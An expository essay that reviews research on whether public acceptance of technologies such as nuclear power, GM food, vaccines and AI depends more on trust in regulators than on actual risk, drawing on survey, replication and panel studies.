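# Trust in Regulators and Public Acceptance of Advanced AI

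## The claim and the terms it needs

Public acceptance of a risky technology can mean liking it, using it, tolerating its use by others, or supporting rules that permit it. Researchers have studied acceptance of nuclear power, pesticides, genetically modified food, vaccines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), a review of the field, the psychologist Michael Siegrist noted that many studies use trust to explain acceptance, but that its importance has often been disputed.

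In the popular version of the explanation, people accept a risky technology when they trust its regulators, and that trust matters more than how dangerous the technology is. Regulators are the public bodies that oversee a technology, such as a medicines agency or a nuclear inspectorate. Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, made a similar case in The Manila Times (2026). She blamed the decline in vaccine confidence less on new scientific evidence than on falling trust in institutions, and she warned AI companies that their own success may depend on trust in government. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* turns the idea into policy advice, presenting public trust as a way to speed up the adoption of AI in Britain.

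The testable claim is that acceptance of a technology varies more with trust in its regulator than with the technology's actual risk, across countries, groups of people and years. If so, two countries that license the same vaccine, with the same side effects, should differ in how readily people take it whenever they differ in trust in the regulator. A technology could also lose support while becoming safer, if trust in its regulator fell.

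Some international comparisons fit the claim. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Woods pointed to South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are more excited about AI than Americans are and at least half agree that they trust the government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But that question measures trust in government in general, and five countries picked to illustrate a point can't establish a pattern.

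### Why people might judge the overseer

The claim is plausible because almost nobody can inspect the technology. Woods observed that most people cannot evaluate the methods of a clinical trial or a company's claims about the safety of a language model. Familiarity with AI does not help much. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 study led from Rutgers University, asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 percent, and daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics.

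Choice also matters, because a climber picks her own risks but a family living near a reactor does not. Britain's industrial-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, pointed out in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that when society takes on a risk collectively, the people who bear it no longer make the relevant judgement. They may reasonably want to know who controls the danger, and how.

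If the argument from ignorance is right, trust should matter most among people who feel they know least. A study of 90 students found that pattern in 2000. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards and found a small difference in the opposite direction. So people may well judge the overseer, but perhaps not because they feel ignorant.

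### Trust and trustworthiness

Academic definitions of trust differ by discipline, and none has become standard. *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) provides the definition closest to the claim, describing social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, medicine, the environment and similar matters. Trust in the regulator is narrower. It is a willingness to rely on the body that oversees a particular technology because one expects it to be competent and to mean well. A father who lets a nurse vaccinate his daughter because the medicines agency approved the vaccine trusts the regulator in this sense. He has not read the trial, but he assumes that somebody at the agency did and would have objected to a bad result.

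That assumption has two parts, competence and good intentions, and they can come apart. An agency full of excellent toxicologists who hope for jobs in the industry has the first without the second. An honest office with three staff and no laboratory has the reverse. Pauer and colleagues measured the parts separately, each on a seven-point scale:

- For competence, they asked "how much confidence do you have in the authorities regulating the following items?"
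- For good intentions, they asked how far respondents thought "the authorities are motivated to prevent negative consequences" of each item.

The question used to measure competence doesn't mention it, so someone who thinks the authorities are able but corrupt could sensibly answer "no confidence at all". Other researchers divide trust differently. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) adds integrity as a third component and criticises the common practice of measuring trust in government with one generic question. *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003) uses "trust" only for reliance based on shared values and "confidence" for reliance based on past performance. Two surveys that report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

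A regulator is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and independent, whatever the public believes. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, reported that industry nominated some members of the commission above it, but that the law barred the commission from instructing the Executive on any particular licence. This law made the Executive more independent even if nobody living near a power station had heard of it.

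The distinction matters because the public may rely on an agency that the industry has captured, or refuse to rely on one that does its job well. Raising trust is therefore not good in itself. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites an argument by Busuioc and Maggetti that governments should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than as much trust as possible.

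### Which institution people trust

Much of the evidence for the claim measures trust in something other than a regulator. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, for example, 38 percent of respondents cited lack of trust in AI as a barrier to adopting it. Trust in a regulator gets confused with trust in at least four other things.

Trust in regulators can differ from trust in AI developers, even when overall levels of distrust are similar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found in February 2026 that 67 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a separate question, about six in ten said they were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports whose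 judgement on AI regulation respondents would trust more, their member of Congress or the chief executive of an AI company. Overall, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose the chief executive and 40 percent were unsure. Among daily AI users, 44 percent chose the chief executive and 34 percent chose their member of Congress.

The government of the day is harder to separate from the regulator, especially in the United States, which has no single AI regulator that pollsters can ask about. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the pattern in an earlier survey taken before the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Some respondents were probably expressing a view of the president. People other than politicians could also oversee AI. *Americans want AI guardrails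 but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits more than either politicians or technology companies to set limits on AI.

Trust in public institutions does not automatically extend to a new technology. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a survey in which 72 percent of Danes trusted the news in their country and 32 percent trusted ChatGPT.

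Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples of the World Values Survey, which asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer in the pooled data and among the leading predictors in every country. This optimism is different from trust in a regulator, but it could explain a link between that trust and acceptance of AI. If people who are optimistic about science tend both to trust regulators and to welcome AI, the two attitudes will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

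### Actual and perceived risk

The Health and Safety Executive defined risk as the chance of something adverse together with its consequences, so an estimate has to specify the event, its probability and its severity. Actual risk here means the best available estimate of the probability and size of harm, with its uncertainty. The Executive could put the risk of death from lightning at one in ten million per person per year because long records exist. Estimates for the most capable AI systems, and for harms that have never happened, vary widely and are highly uncertain.

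Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge a technology to be. Pauer and colleagues asked people to rate, from one to seven, how risky each of 33 items was for their country as a whole. Nuclear power averaged 4.57 and car travel 3.88, although cars kill people every day. The Executive put the British toll at the time at more than 5,000 a year. Such a gap need not be a mistake because, as the Executive pointed out, the same chance of death from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone. People may dread one more, or have less choice about it.

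### Four kinds of acceptance

Accepting AI can mean four separate things: having a favourable attitude towards it, using it personally, tolerating its use by others, or supporting permissive policy. A woman might use a chatbot every morning to draft her emails and find it useful, but also think the company behind it is reckless, want the government to restrain it, and sign a petition against the data centre planned for the edge of her town. Whether she accepts AI depends on which kind of acceptance is meant.

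She is not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a panel of 1,320 American adults in June and July, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day.

| Kind of acceptance | Closest measure in the survey | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude | Expect a positive impact on the country over ten years | 29% | 9% |
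| Personal use | Frequency of use in the past month | Many times or more | Never |
| Toleration | Oppose new data centres in their area | 60% | 64% |
| Permissive policy | Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 71% |

Heavy users are three times as likely as non-users to expect good things from AI, but the two groups hardly differ on regulation and data centres. The four kinds also change separately over time. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and summer rounds of the survey, while the share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed.

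The Health and Safety Executive distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it in a narrower sense, which means being willing to take the risk pretty well as it is. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. Because this definition already includes confidence in control, researchers who measure toleration this way would learn very little from finding that it correlates with trust in the regulator. They need to ask about the two separately.

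Legitimacy and backlash are related to trust and acceptance but distinct from them. A decision is legitimate when a rightful authority makes it through a fair procedure, and people may recognise its legitimacy even when they dislike the result. Backlash is resistance strong enough to stop, reverse or restrict a deployment, and a majority can disapprove of a technology for years without producing one.

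### Five premises

The claim bundles together five premises, and each could fail without the others.

1. Acceptance follows actual risk only loosely. This would be false if acceptance rose and fell in step with the best estimates of harm across technologies, countries and years. A loose fit alone doesn't show that trust fills the gap, since people also weigh benefits.

2. Acceptance goes with trust in the regulator. The premise fails if people who trust the regulator turn out to be no more accepting than otherwise similar people who do not. It could even fail in reverse, because, as Flanders and Nungsari note, AI may appeal to some people precisely as a substitute for human institutions they distrust. A link that exists may also be weak. In the study by Pauer and colleagues the correlation between trust in authorities and perceived risk was −0.22, so that trust accounted for about 5 percent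 of the differences between people.

3. Trust is a cause of acceptance. It may instead be a result, if people who already like a technology think well of whoever oversees it. Siegrist warned that most studies are surveys, which offer little information about cause, and called for experiments. The damaging finding here would be an event or experiment that changed trust and left acceptance where it was.

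4. When a regulator loses the public's trust, acceptance falls even though the risk has not changed. A scandal that ruined an agency's reputation while people went on buying the product would count against this. So would a fall in acceptance that tracked real news about the danger.

5. All of this carries over to AI. For personal use, the American figures already look awkward. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although the wording of the question changed. Over the same period the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI went up from 62 to 67 percent. National totals cannot show whether the new users were the distrustful ones. If surveys that follow the same individuals showed people taking up AI, or coming to favour looser rules for it, regardless of how far they trusted its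 regulator, the comparison with vaccines and food would fail for those kinds of acceptance.

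## How judgements of risk depend on the hazard and on trust in its regulator

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr examined how closely acceptance follows actual risk, treating the death rates that a society already lived with as evidence of what it would accept. He reasoned that societies find an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial and error. His best-known conclusion was that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from services imposed on them, such as an electricity supply, when the benefits are similar.

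Starr also warned that when people have no choice about a risk, the influence of authorities can disturb the relation between the benefits they gain and the risks they accept. Another weakness of his method is that a high death rate may persist because the victims don't know about it or can't stop it, rather than because they accept it.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also rated nine qualities of each hazard, such as how new it was, whether people took it on voluntarily, and whether it killed one person at a time or many at once. Two dimensions, dread and the unknown, accounted for most of the variation in these qualities. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed catastrophic, fatal and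 frightening at gut level, and high on the unknown if they seemed new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the exercise with 75 American online workers in 2013. The new ranking of the 30 risks correlated with the old one at 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Participants gave the safest item a score of 10 and scaled the others against it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50. In the same year, more than 30,000 people died on American roads, about one in every 10,000 residents, while radiation from American power reactors is not known to have killed any member of the public. One year's deaths can understate the risk of a technology whose accidents are rare and large, but the participants' ranking of these two still contradicts the record of deaths.

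Benefit cannot explain this gap, because a separate group rated the two technologies almost equally beneficial, at 58 and 60. But on a seven-point scale, nuclear power scored 5.3 for dread and cars 2.6. Participants also thought that personal skill or care offered much less protection against a reactor than against a car. Slovic's group drew up similar profiles for about 90 hazards. According to the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, people considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable, and microwave ovens poorly understood but voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

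A high risk rating does not always mean that people reject a technology. Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked how much safer each item would have to become before its risk was acceptable. Those who had rated the risks wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer but nuclear power only two and a half times safer. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet the average answer was that their current risk was about right. In 1978, people wanted the biggest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of about 0.7. In 2013, that relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, and so was the link between a technology's benefit and how much risk people would accept from it. Seventy-five people are too few to settle the matter, but these results are a reason not to use perceived risk as a measure of acceptance.

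People's fears are not arbitrary. According to the entry on risk in Econlib's encyclopedia, the most dangerous activities are the ones most of us would guess, such as motorcycling, firefighting and coal mining, although many newer worries concern risks far smaller than people suppose. *Exposure to Risk and Trust in Information* reviews a varied set of cases and likewise concludes that the strength of people's reactions is related to how severe the hazard actually is. So the first premise of the claim, that acceptance follows actual risk only loosely, holds up reasonably well, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the two are unrelated.

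### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Neither the 1978 survey nor its repetition asked about regulators. Siegrist and the psychologist George Cvetkovich made the argument from ignorance more precise by proposing that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge of a hazard. Someone who has cycled for years can judge the risk of cycling from experience, but they have little basis for judging the risk of a herbicide except their opinion of the people in charge of it.

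In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) had about 90 American students rate 25 hazards for risk, benefit, how much they knew about each one, and how much they trusted the authorities managing it. For hazards the students knew little about, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit. For familiar hazards, trust was not significantly related to either judgement. The students also tended to see riskier hazards as less beneficial, and this tendency weakened once the analysis took trust into account. That would make sense if trust influenced both judgements, though a general liking for a technology could produce the same pattern.

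With only 90 people, however, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.2, and the argument depended on comparing such correlations across hazards. Pauer and colleagues list later studies of student loans and environmental pollution that supported the theory, and others of meat eating and climate change that did not. Most of these studies looked at a single hazard, so nobody could tell whether the theory was wrong in general or only for that hazard.

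### The replication

Pauer and colleagues' repeat of the study avoided both weaknesses. They preregistered the main analysis, publishing the plan in advance so that they could not pick the most flattering method afterwards. Their 1,070 participants, whose average age was 27, were 446 paid online workers in the United States and students at universities in Germany and the Netherlands. In 2022 each participant rated 33 hazards, the original 25 and eight more, which gave 35,310 sets of answers. The trust ratings concerned "the authorities regulating" each item. The researchers also measured perceived risk and perceived benefit to the respondent's country, but not acceptance of any kind.

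The main model adjusts for the tendency of some people to rate everything as dangerous, and for hazards that nearly everyone rates as dangerous. After these adjustments, people saw slightly less risk in a hazard when they trusted its regulators more than they usually trust regulators. An increase of one standard deviation in trust, which is a fairly ordinary difference, was associated with a decrease of 0.16 standard deviations in perceived risk and an equal increase in perceived benefit. Both estimates are precise because there were so many answers.

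The theory about knowledge did much worse. It predicts that trust has a weaker effect on perceived risk among people who feel they know a lot, but the effect was −0.18 in that group and −0.15 among people who felt they knew relatively little. Pauer and colleagues still found this small reversal when they controlled for age, education and politics, when they kept only the original 25 hazards, and when they used the original study's statistical method. In their main analysis, knowledge made no reliable difference to the effect of trust on perceived benefit. Results for a few individual hazards, including asteroid impacts, matched the theory's prediction, while results for bicycles showed the opposite pattern.

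Pauer and colleagues suggest that the result from 2000 may have been a false positive from a small sample, or that the internet has since made people more willing to rely on their own judgement. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Not knowing may also mean different things to different people. In *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) followed up a survey in Norfolk, England, with focus groups. Participants held several views of their own ignorance at once. They said that what you don't know about doesn't worry you, but also that knowing more would give them more control. They also said that people in government and business were hiding what they knew, and someone who blames the authorities for her ignorance is unlikely to respond to it by trusting them.

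Pauer and colleagues then found another possible explanation in personal control. They asked people how much control they felt they had over each hazard's effects on their lives, on a scale from much less than they would like to much more than they would like. Trust was linked slightly more strongly to lower perceived risk among people who felt short of control (−0.13) than among those who felt they had plenty (−0.10). This fits compensatory control theory, which holds that people who cannot manage a threat themselves regain a sense of order by relying on someone powerful who can.

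The contrast was clearest for hazards that people met often in daily life. For these, the link was −0.27 when people felt they lacked control and −0.20 when they did not. An illness going round the office would be an example of a hazard that people meet often but can only partly control. For hazards people seldom met, control made no difference.

Pauer and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, however, because their preregistered plan mentioned control only vaguely. The overall gap between −0.13 and −0.10 is also small. Trust predicted lower perceived risk at every level of control in the data, so a lack of control at most strengthens the link between the two.

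### Differences between people and between hazards

The modest share of the differences between people that trust accounts for comes from squaring a correlation. Pauer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over all 33 hazards before they correlated trust with perceived risk. The square gives the share of the variance, a measure of how widely people differ, that the two ratings have in common:

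(−0.22)² = 0.048, or about 5 percent.

On the seven-point scale, people's average risk ratings had a standard deviation of 0.79, and their average trust ratings had one of 1.00. A person who scores one point higher on trust should therefore score about 0.22 × 0.79 = 0.17 points lower on perceived risk. Someone guessing a stranger's average risk rating would typically be off by 0.79 points, or by 0.77 if they knew how much the stranger trusted the authorities.

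A second calculation starts from the individual ratings before any averaging. Their total variance has three parts: differences between hazards, differences between people, and everything left over, which includes one person's particular horror of one particular hazard as well as plain noise. Pauer and colleagues estimated the first part as

variance between hazards ÷ total variance = 0.294, or 29.4 percent.

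Differences between people made up 15.9 percent of the variation in the ratings, which leaves 54.7 percent for the rest. The 5 percent from the first calculation is a share of the differences between people only, so it comes to about 0.05 × 15.9, or less than 1 percent, of all the variation. A person's trust also varies from one hazard to the next. The effect of −0.16 describes that part, and squaring it gives a rough figure of under 3 percent.

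The 29.4 percent covers every way in which hazards differ, including how much people trust the authorities that regulate them, so it does not show that the nature of the hazard matters many times more than trust. The table shows average ratings for 12 of the 33 hazards in the study by Pauer and colleagues, ordered from the most trusted authorities to the least.

| Hazard | Mean trust in the authorities regulating it (1–7) | Mean perceived risk (1–7) | Rank by perceived risk |
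|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5.11 | 3.20 | 9 |
| Bicycles | 4.95 | 2.23 | 12 |
| Vaccinations | 4.79 | 2.40 | 11 |
| Car travel | 4.46 | 3.88 | 7 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.30 | 3.27 | 8 |
| Biotechnology | 4.27 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Asbestos | 4.12 | 4.71 | 3 |
| Nuclear power | 3.85 | 4.57 | 4 |
| Pesticides | 3.54 | 4.35 | 6 |
| Smoking | 3.35 | 5.53 | 2 |
| Social media | 2.77 | 4.39 | 5 |
| Climate change | 2.64 | 6.02 | 1 |

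Hazards with higher average trust tend to have lower average perceived risk. Across all 33 hazards, the correlation between the two averages is about −0.73, so they share about 53 percent of their variance. This is more than ten times the share found when comparing individual people in the same data.

This is partly because averaging removes the personal quirks and noise that weaken correlations between individuals. Individual ratings of nuclear power's risk vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.91, but the average of 1,070 such ratings has a standard error of only about 0.06.

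Hazards also differ in many ways at once. Bicycles are familiar, voluntary and useful, and hardly anyone dreads them. Climate change is none of these, and no single agency regulates it in the way that a medicines agency regulates vaccines. A respondent who reports little confidence in the authorities "regulating" climate change may just mean that the problem remains unsolved. In that case, the size of the risk explains the low trust, not the other way round.

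Marris and colleagues asked 131 people in Norfolk about 13 risks and found that correlations between average ratings can differ greatly from correlations between individuals' ratings. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived delay of effects was 0.74 across the averages for the 13 risks, but 0.30 across individuals' ratings of sunbathing. The risks that people on average considered unfair were also the ones they found unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78, but this pattern did not hold across individuals.

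Across hazards, one extra point of trust in the regulator goes with about 1.1 points less perceived risk, but across people it goes with only 0.17 points less. A government that used the first figure to predict the effect of a trust-building campaign would expect about six times the reduction in perceived risk that it would expect from the second. Even a prediction based on the second figure assumes that trust causes the lower perceived risk.

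The 29.4 percent attributed to differences between hazards mixes real danger with dread, benefit, news coverage and trust, in unknown proportions. Smoking scores far above vaccination, as it should, but nuclear power also scores above car travel. Separating these influences would require an estimate of the actual harm from each hazard, and for lobbying or social media it is hard to say what that estimate should count. The study therefore leaves open the central question in the popular claim, whether trust matters more than how dangerous a technology is.

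### Doubts about what anyone knows

Well before the replication, *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (Sjöberg, 2001) argued that other researchers had overstated the importance of trust. The correlations between trust and perceived risk were only about 0.3, so trust accounted for about 9 percent of the variance, even though experts often attributed public worry about nuclear power or genetically modified food to a lack of trust.

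Sjöberg argued that people doubt whether anyone knows enough about the effects of technology. Someone may believe that their country's nuclear inspectors are competent and honest, and still suspect that buried waste will have effects in 300 years that no inspector has thought of. In his surveys, members of the public and politicians believed that technology has many unknown effects, and this belief explained their risk judgements better than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste seemed to think that little in their field was unknown.

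In a later paper, *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) separated social trust, which people place in organisations and those who run them, from trust in science itself, and concluded that social trust had only a marginal influence by comparison. He was just as critical of Slovic's approach, arguing that novelty matters little, that researchers had measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. The model did somewhat better in data from Marris and colleagues, where the qualities of a hazard explained up to half of the variation between individuals in some cases.

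If Sjöberg is right, a government could appoint a first-rate regulator that the public trusts, and people could still be nearly as worried as before. But his result should be treated with care, because saying that a technology has many unknown effects is close to saying that it is risky, so a strong correlation between the two answers is not very surprising. Other surveys used a more neutral question and found a weaker link. In Norfolk, people's opinion of how well scientists understood a hazard did not predict how risky they thought it was. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought that scientists understood the risks of nuclear power rather well, but still ranked it the second riskiest of the 30. Perhaps people can believe that scientists understand the known dangers and still worry about dangers that scientists have not identified.

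Siegrist answered the general objection in his review of the field, concluding that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that researchers also need to ask which form of trust people are relying on. Some of the evidence supports him. Pauer and colleagues found that the correlation between trust and perceived risk differed considerably between hazards. They also note that it can become positive, because people who trust the authorities tend to believe their warnings. Averaging strong, weak and reversed correlations across many hazards would produce a modest one, such as Sjöberg's 0.3.

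Knowing that the importance of trust depends on the hazard is useful only if someone can predict which hazards it matters for. The idea that trust replaces knowledge was one such prediction, but it failed its largest test. Until another rule passes a preregistered test, there is no good basis for assuming that trust in the regulator will count heavily for a new technology.

### Losing trust and regaining it

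Trust might predict judgements of risk only weakly in ordinary times and still become important when something goes wrong. Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In his research on nuclear energy, people reported that bad events would change their trust far more than good ones. Bad news is more visible than good news, attracts more reporting and seems more credible. A few failures can also ruin a reputation for reliability that took many successes to build.

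Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also found that people interpret events to suit their existing opinions, so those inclined to accept the technology reacted less negatively to bad news than its opponents did. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered. Existing trust may therefore soften the effect of bad news. For example, trust measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards.

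Such questionnaires record how people say a piece of news would affect their trust. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, instead studied what happened to trust in Britain during a series of alarming news stories. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that genetically modified potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. In 1999 a laboratory study suggested that pollen from modified maize could harm monarch butterflies. In May 2000 news broke that farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved modified rapeseed. The agriculture ministry put the number of farms at up to 600.

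James and Marks used European Commission surveys from 1996, 1999 and 2002 to follow confidence in the organisations that developed and controlled biotechnology. Their overall figures combine confidence in industry, universities and government, so they do not measure trust in the regulator alone, although confidence in each of the three moved the same way. The share of people with confidence fell from 40 percent in 1996 to 34 percent in 1999, as Slovic would have predicted. By 2002 it had risen to 50 percent, a much larger change than the fall over the previous three years.

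This is some evidence against the view that lost trust returns slowly, but it doesn't refute the asymmetry principle, which compares the effects of individual good and bad events. Three surveys cannot isolate those effects, and press coverage of the subject had become more favourable after 1999. James and Marks attribute the recovery to people's existing attitudes together with their knowledge of science. They also point out that none of the feared harms to health or the environment had occurred, so confidence fell and then recovered without any observed harm from the technology.

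## Whether trust produces acceptance or follows from it

A general liking or dislike of a technology could by itself produce the link between trust and perceived risk. A woman who finds genetically modified food disgusting might tell a pollster that it is dangerous and that she distrusts the agency that approved it, although she has never thought about the agency before. Her neighbour, who likes the idea of crops that need less spraying, might give the opposite answers.

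In *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) compare this possibility with the usual explanation. Arrows in the diagrams below run from cause to effect.

- Causal-chain account: trust in the regulator → lower perceived risk → acceptance of the technology
- Associationist account: trust in the regulator ← general liking for the technology → lower perceived risk

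If the causal-chain account is right, a food agency that earns more trust will also win acceptance for the products it approves. On the associationist account, the agency may have other good reasons to behave better, but doing so won't change what people think of the food.

### Comparing people who like the technology equally

The two accounts make different predictions about people who like a technology equally well. On the associationist account, trust and perceived risk are connected only through liking, so trusting and distrustful people in such a group should see the same amount of risk. On the causal-chain account, the trusting people should still see less risk.

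Researchers test this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together once a third is held constant. With T for trust, R for perceived risk, L for liking and r for the correlation between a pair of them, the formula is

partial correlation of T and R = (r_TR − r_TL × r_RL) ÷ √[(1 − r_TL²) × (1 − r_RL²)].

Suppose that trust and perceived risk correlate at −0.42, and liking and perceived risk at −0.70. If the associationist account is true, trust and liking must correlate at 0.60, because 0.60 × −0.70 = −0.42. The partial correlation between trust and perceived risk, controlling for liking, is then zero. If the causal-chain account is true, liking is a form of acceptance and comes last in the chain, so its correlation with trust is −0.42 × −0.70 = 0.29. The partial correlation is then −0.31, about three quarters of the original correlation.

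Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the accounts using three separate datasets on British public opinion of genetically modified food. They studied trust in the regulation of the food's risks, which is closer to the popular claim than what most of the literature studies, and acceptance of the food itself. People's general good or bad feeling about the food accounted for a large part of the variation shared by trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptability. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found the food, rather than a cause of it.

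Their result is awkward for the causal-chain account, but it leaves open a different way for trust to matter. Perhaps people who trust the regulator come to like the technology in general, and this liking then colours their judgement of its risks:

trust in the regulator → general liking for the technology → lower perceived risk.

Here too, the link between trust and perceived risk would disappear among people who like the technology equally. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish this account from the associationist one, because the correlations are the same under both and only the order of events differs. Influence may also run in both directions. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, argued that trust in scientific authorities makes people more willing to support genetic modification in farming, but warned that opinions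 may feed back into trust and perceived risk.

### An experiment with beer and yoghurt

In June and July 1999, researchers recruited 1,405 shoppers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain for an experiment in which they recorded the shoppers' attitudes before asking them about trust. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) reported the main results. Scholderer later reanalysed the data in a doctoral dissertation, *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (2004).

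The shoppers first rated the use of gene technology in food production on three seven-point scales, one of which ran from "extremely foolish" to "extremely wise". The researchers turned away anyone who chose the lowest point on all three. Everyone else looked at four beers or four yoghurts, including one labelled as genetically modified.

About 1,200 of the shoppers also received either a four-page brochure with the arguments on both sides or a one-page leaflet about the modified product. The researchers randomly attributed each text to an invented European industry association, an invented consumers' association, or the European Commission, which helps decide which modified foods Europeans may buy. Afterwards the shoppers rated the risks and benefits of genetically modified food, and those who had read a text rated the expertise and trustworthiness of its supposed author.

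If trust drives attitudes, the same leaflet should persuade people more when it comes from an organisation they trust. Frewer and colleagues found that attitudes hardly changed, whichever text people read and whoever had supposedly written it. But people's prior attitudes to the technology did predict how much they trusted the author.

Scholderer found that, overall, prior attitudes to gene technology explained 7 percent of the differences in how people rated the expertise of the leaflet's author and 10 percent of the differences in how they rated its trustworthiness. The author's identity explained 4 and 6 percent. His separate figures for the four countries are a little lower, at 3 to 8 percent for prior attitudes and 2 to 5 percent for identity. Both influences were small, but whether a shopper already liked gene technology mattered more than whether the leaflet came from the industry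 or from a consumers' group.

This is good evidence that a respected name on a leaflet will not persuade people in a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about trust in a regulator, because the Commission's brochure told shoppers nothing about how well the Commission controls risks and so gave them no new reason to rely on it. The researchers also measured trust only at the end. Someone who had distrusted the Commission for years might have disliked modified food for that reason, and his answers would fit the associationist account just as well as those of the woman who finds the food disgusting.

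Scholderer also concluded that a consumers' organisation might lose credibility if it publicly promoted genetically modified food. The experiment can't establish this, because the 200 or so people who received nothing to read did not rate any organisation. Without those ratings, there is no way to tell whether opponents of the technology gave the leaflet's author a low rating because of the leaflet or would have done so anyway.

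### The same people before and after vaccination

Following people over time partly solves this problem, because researchers can compare people who started from the same position and see how their trust changed. In the best example, Alexis Spire and colleagues used a nationally representative study of 80,906 adults in France. They measured trust in the government and in scientists, and the form of acceptance they studied was personal use, in this case getting vaccinated against Covid-19.

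In November 2020, before the vaccination campaign began, interviewers asked people in France whether they would take a free vaccine offered by the social security system (*The social specificities of hostility toward vaccination against Covid-19 in France*). Eight months later, the researchers checked who had been vaccinated. Conway-Moore, Birch and colleagues (2026) give the results in *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a review of 16 studies that followed people over time.

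Among people who had been undecided, those who came to trust the government during the eight months were more likely to get vaccinated than those who never trusted it, with an odds ratio of 1.69. Those who lost their trust were less likely to get vaccinated than those who never had any, with an odds ratio of 0.82. An odds ratio compares two groups' odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of the people who never trusted the government had been vaccinated, the ratios would imply vaccination rates of about 63 percent among those who gained trust and 45 percent among those who lost it. Neither result is likely to be a fluke, as the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 1.46 to 1.94 and from 0.71 to 0.94. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, social class, income and education.

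This is somewhat hard to explain on the associationist account. All these people began undecided about the vaccine, so a difference in their initial attitude to it can't easily explain why some later had it and others did not. The odds for people who kept their trust throughout were 1.71, almost the same as for those who gained it, as one would expect if a person's present trust matters, rather than its history.

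By the same reasoning, however, people who lost their trust should have been about as likely to be vaccinated as those who never had it, but they were less likely. Some of them may have decided against the vaccine first and lost trust in the government afterwards. The change in trust and the vaccination both happened between November 2020 and July 2021, and the data do not show which came first. Someone vaccinated without trouble in May might well have trusted the government more by July.

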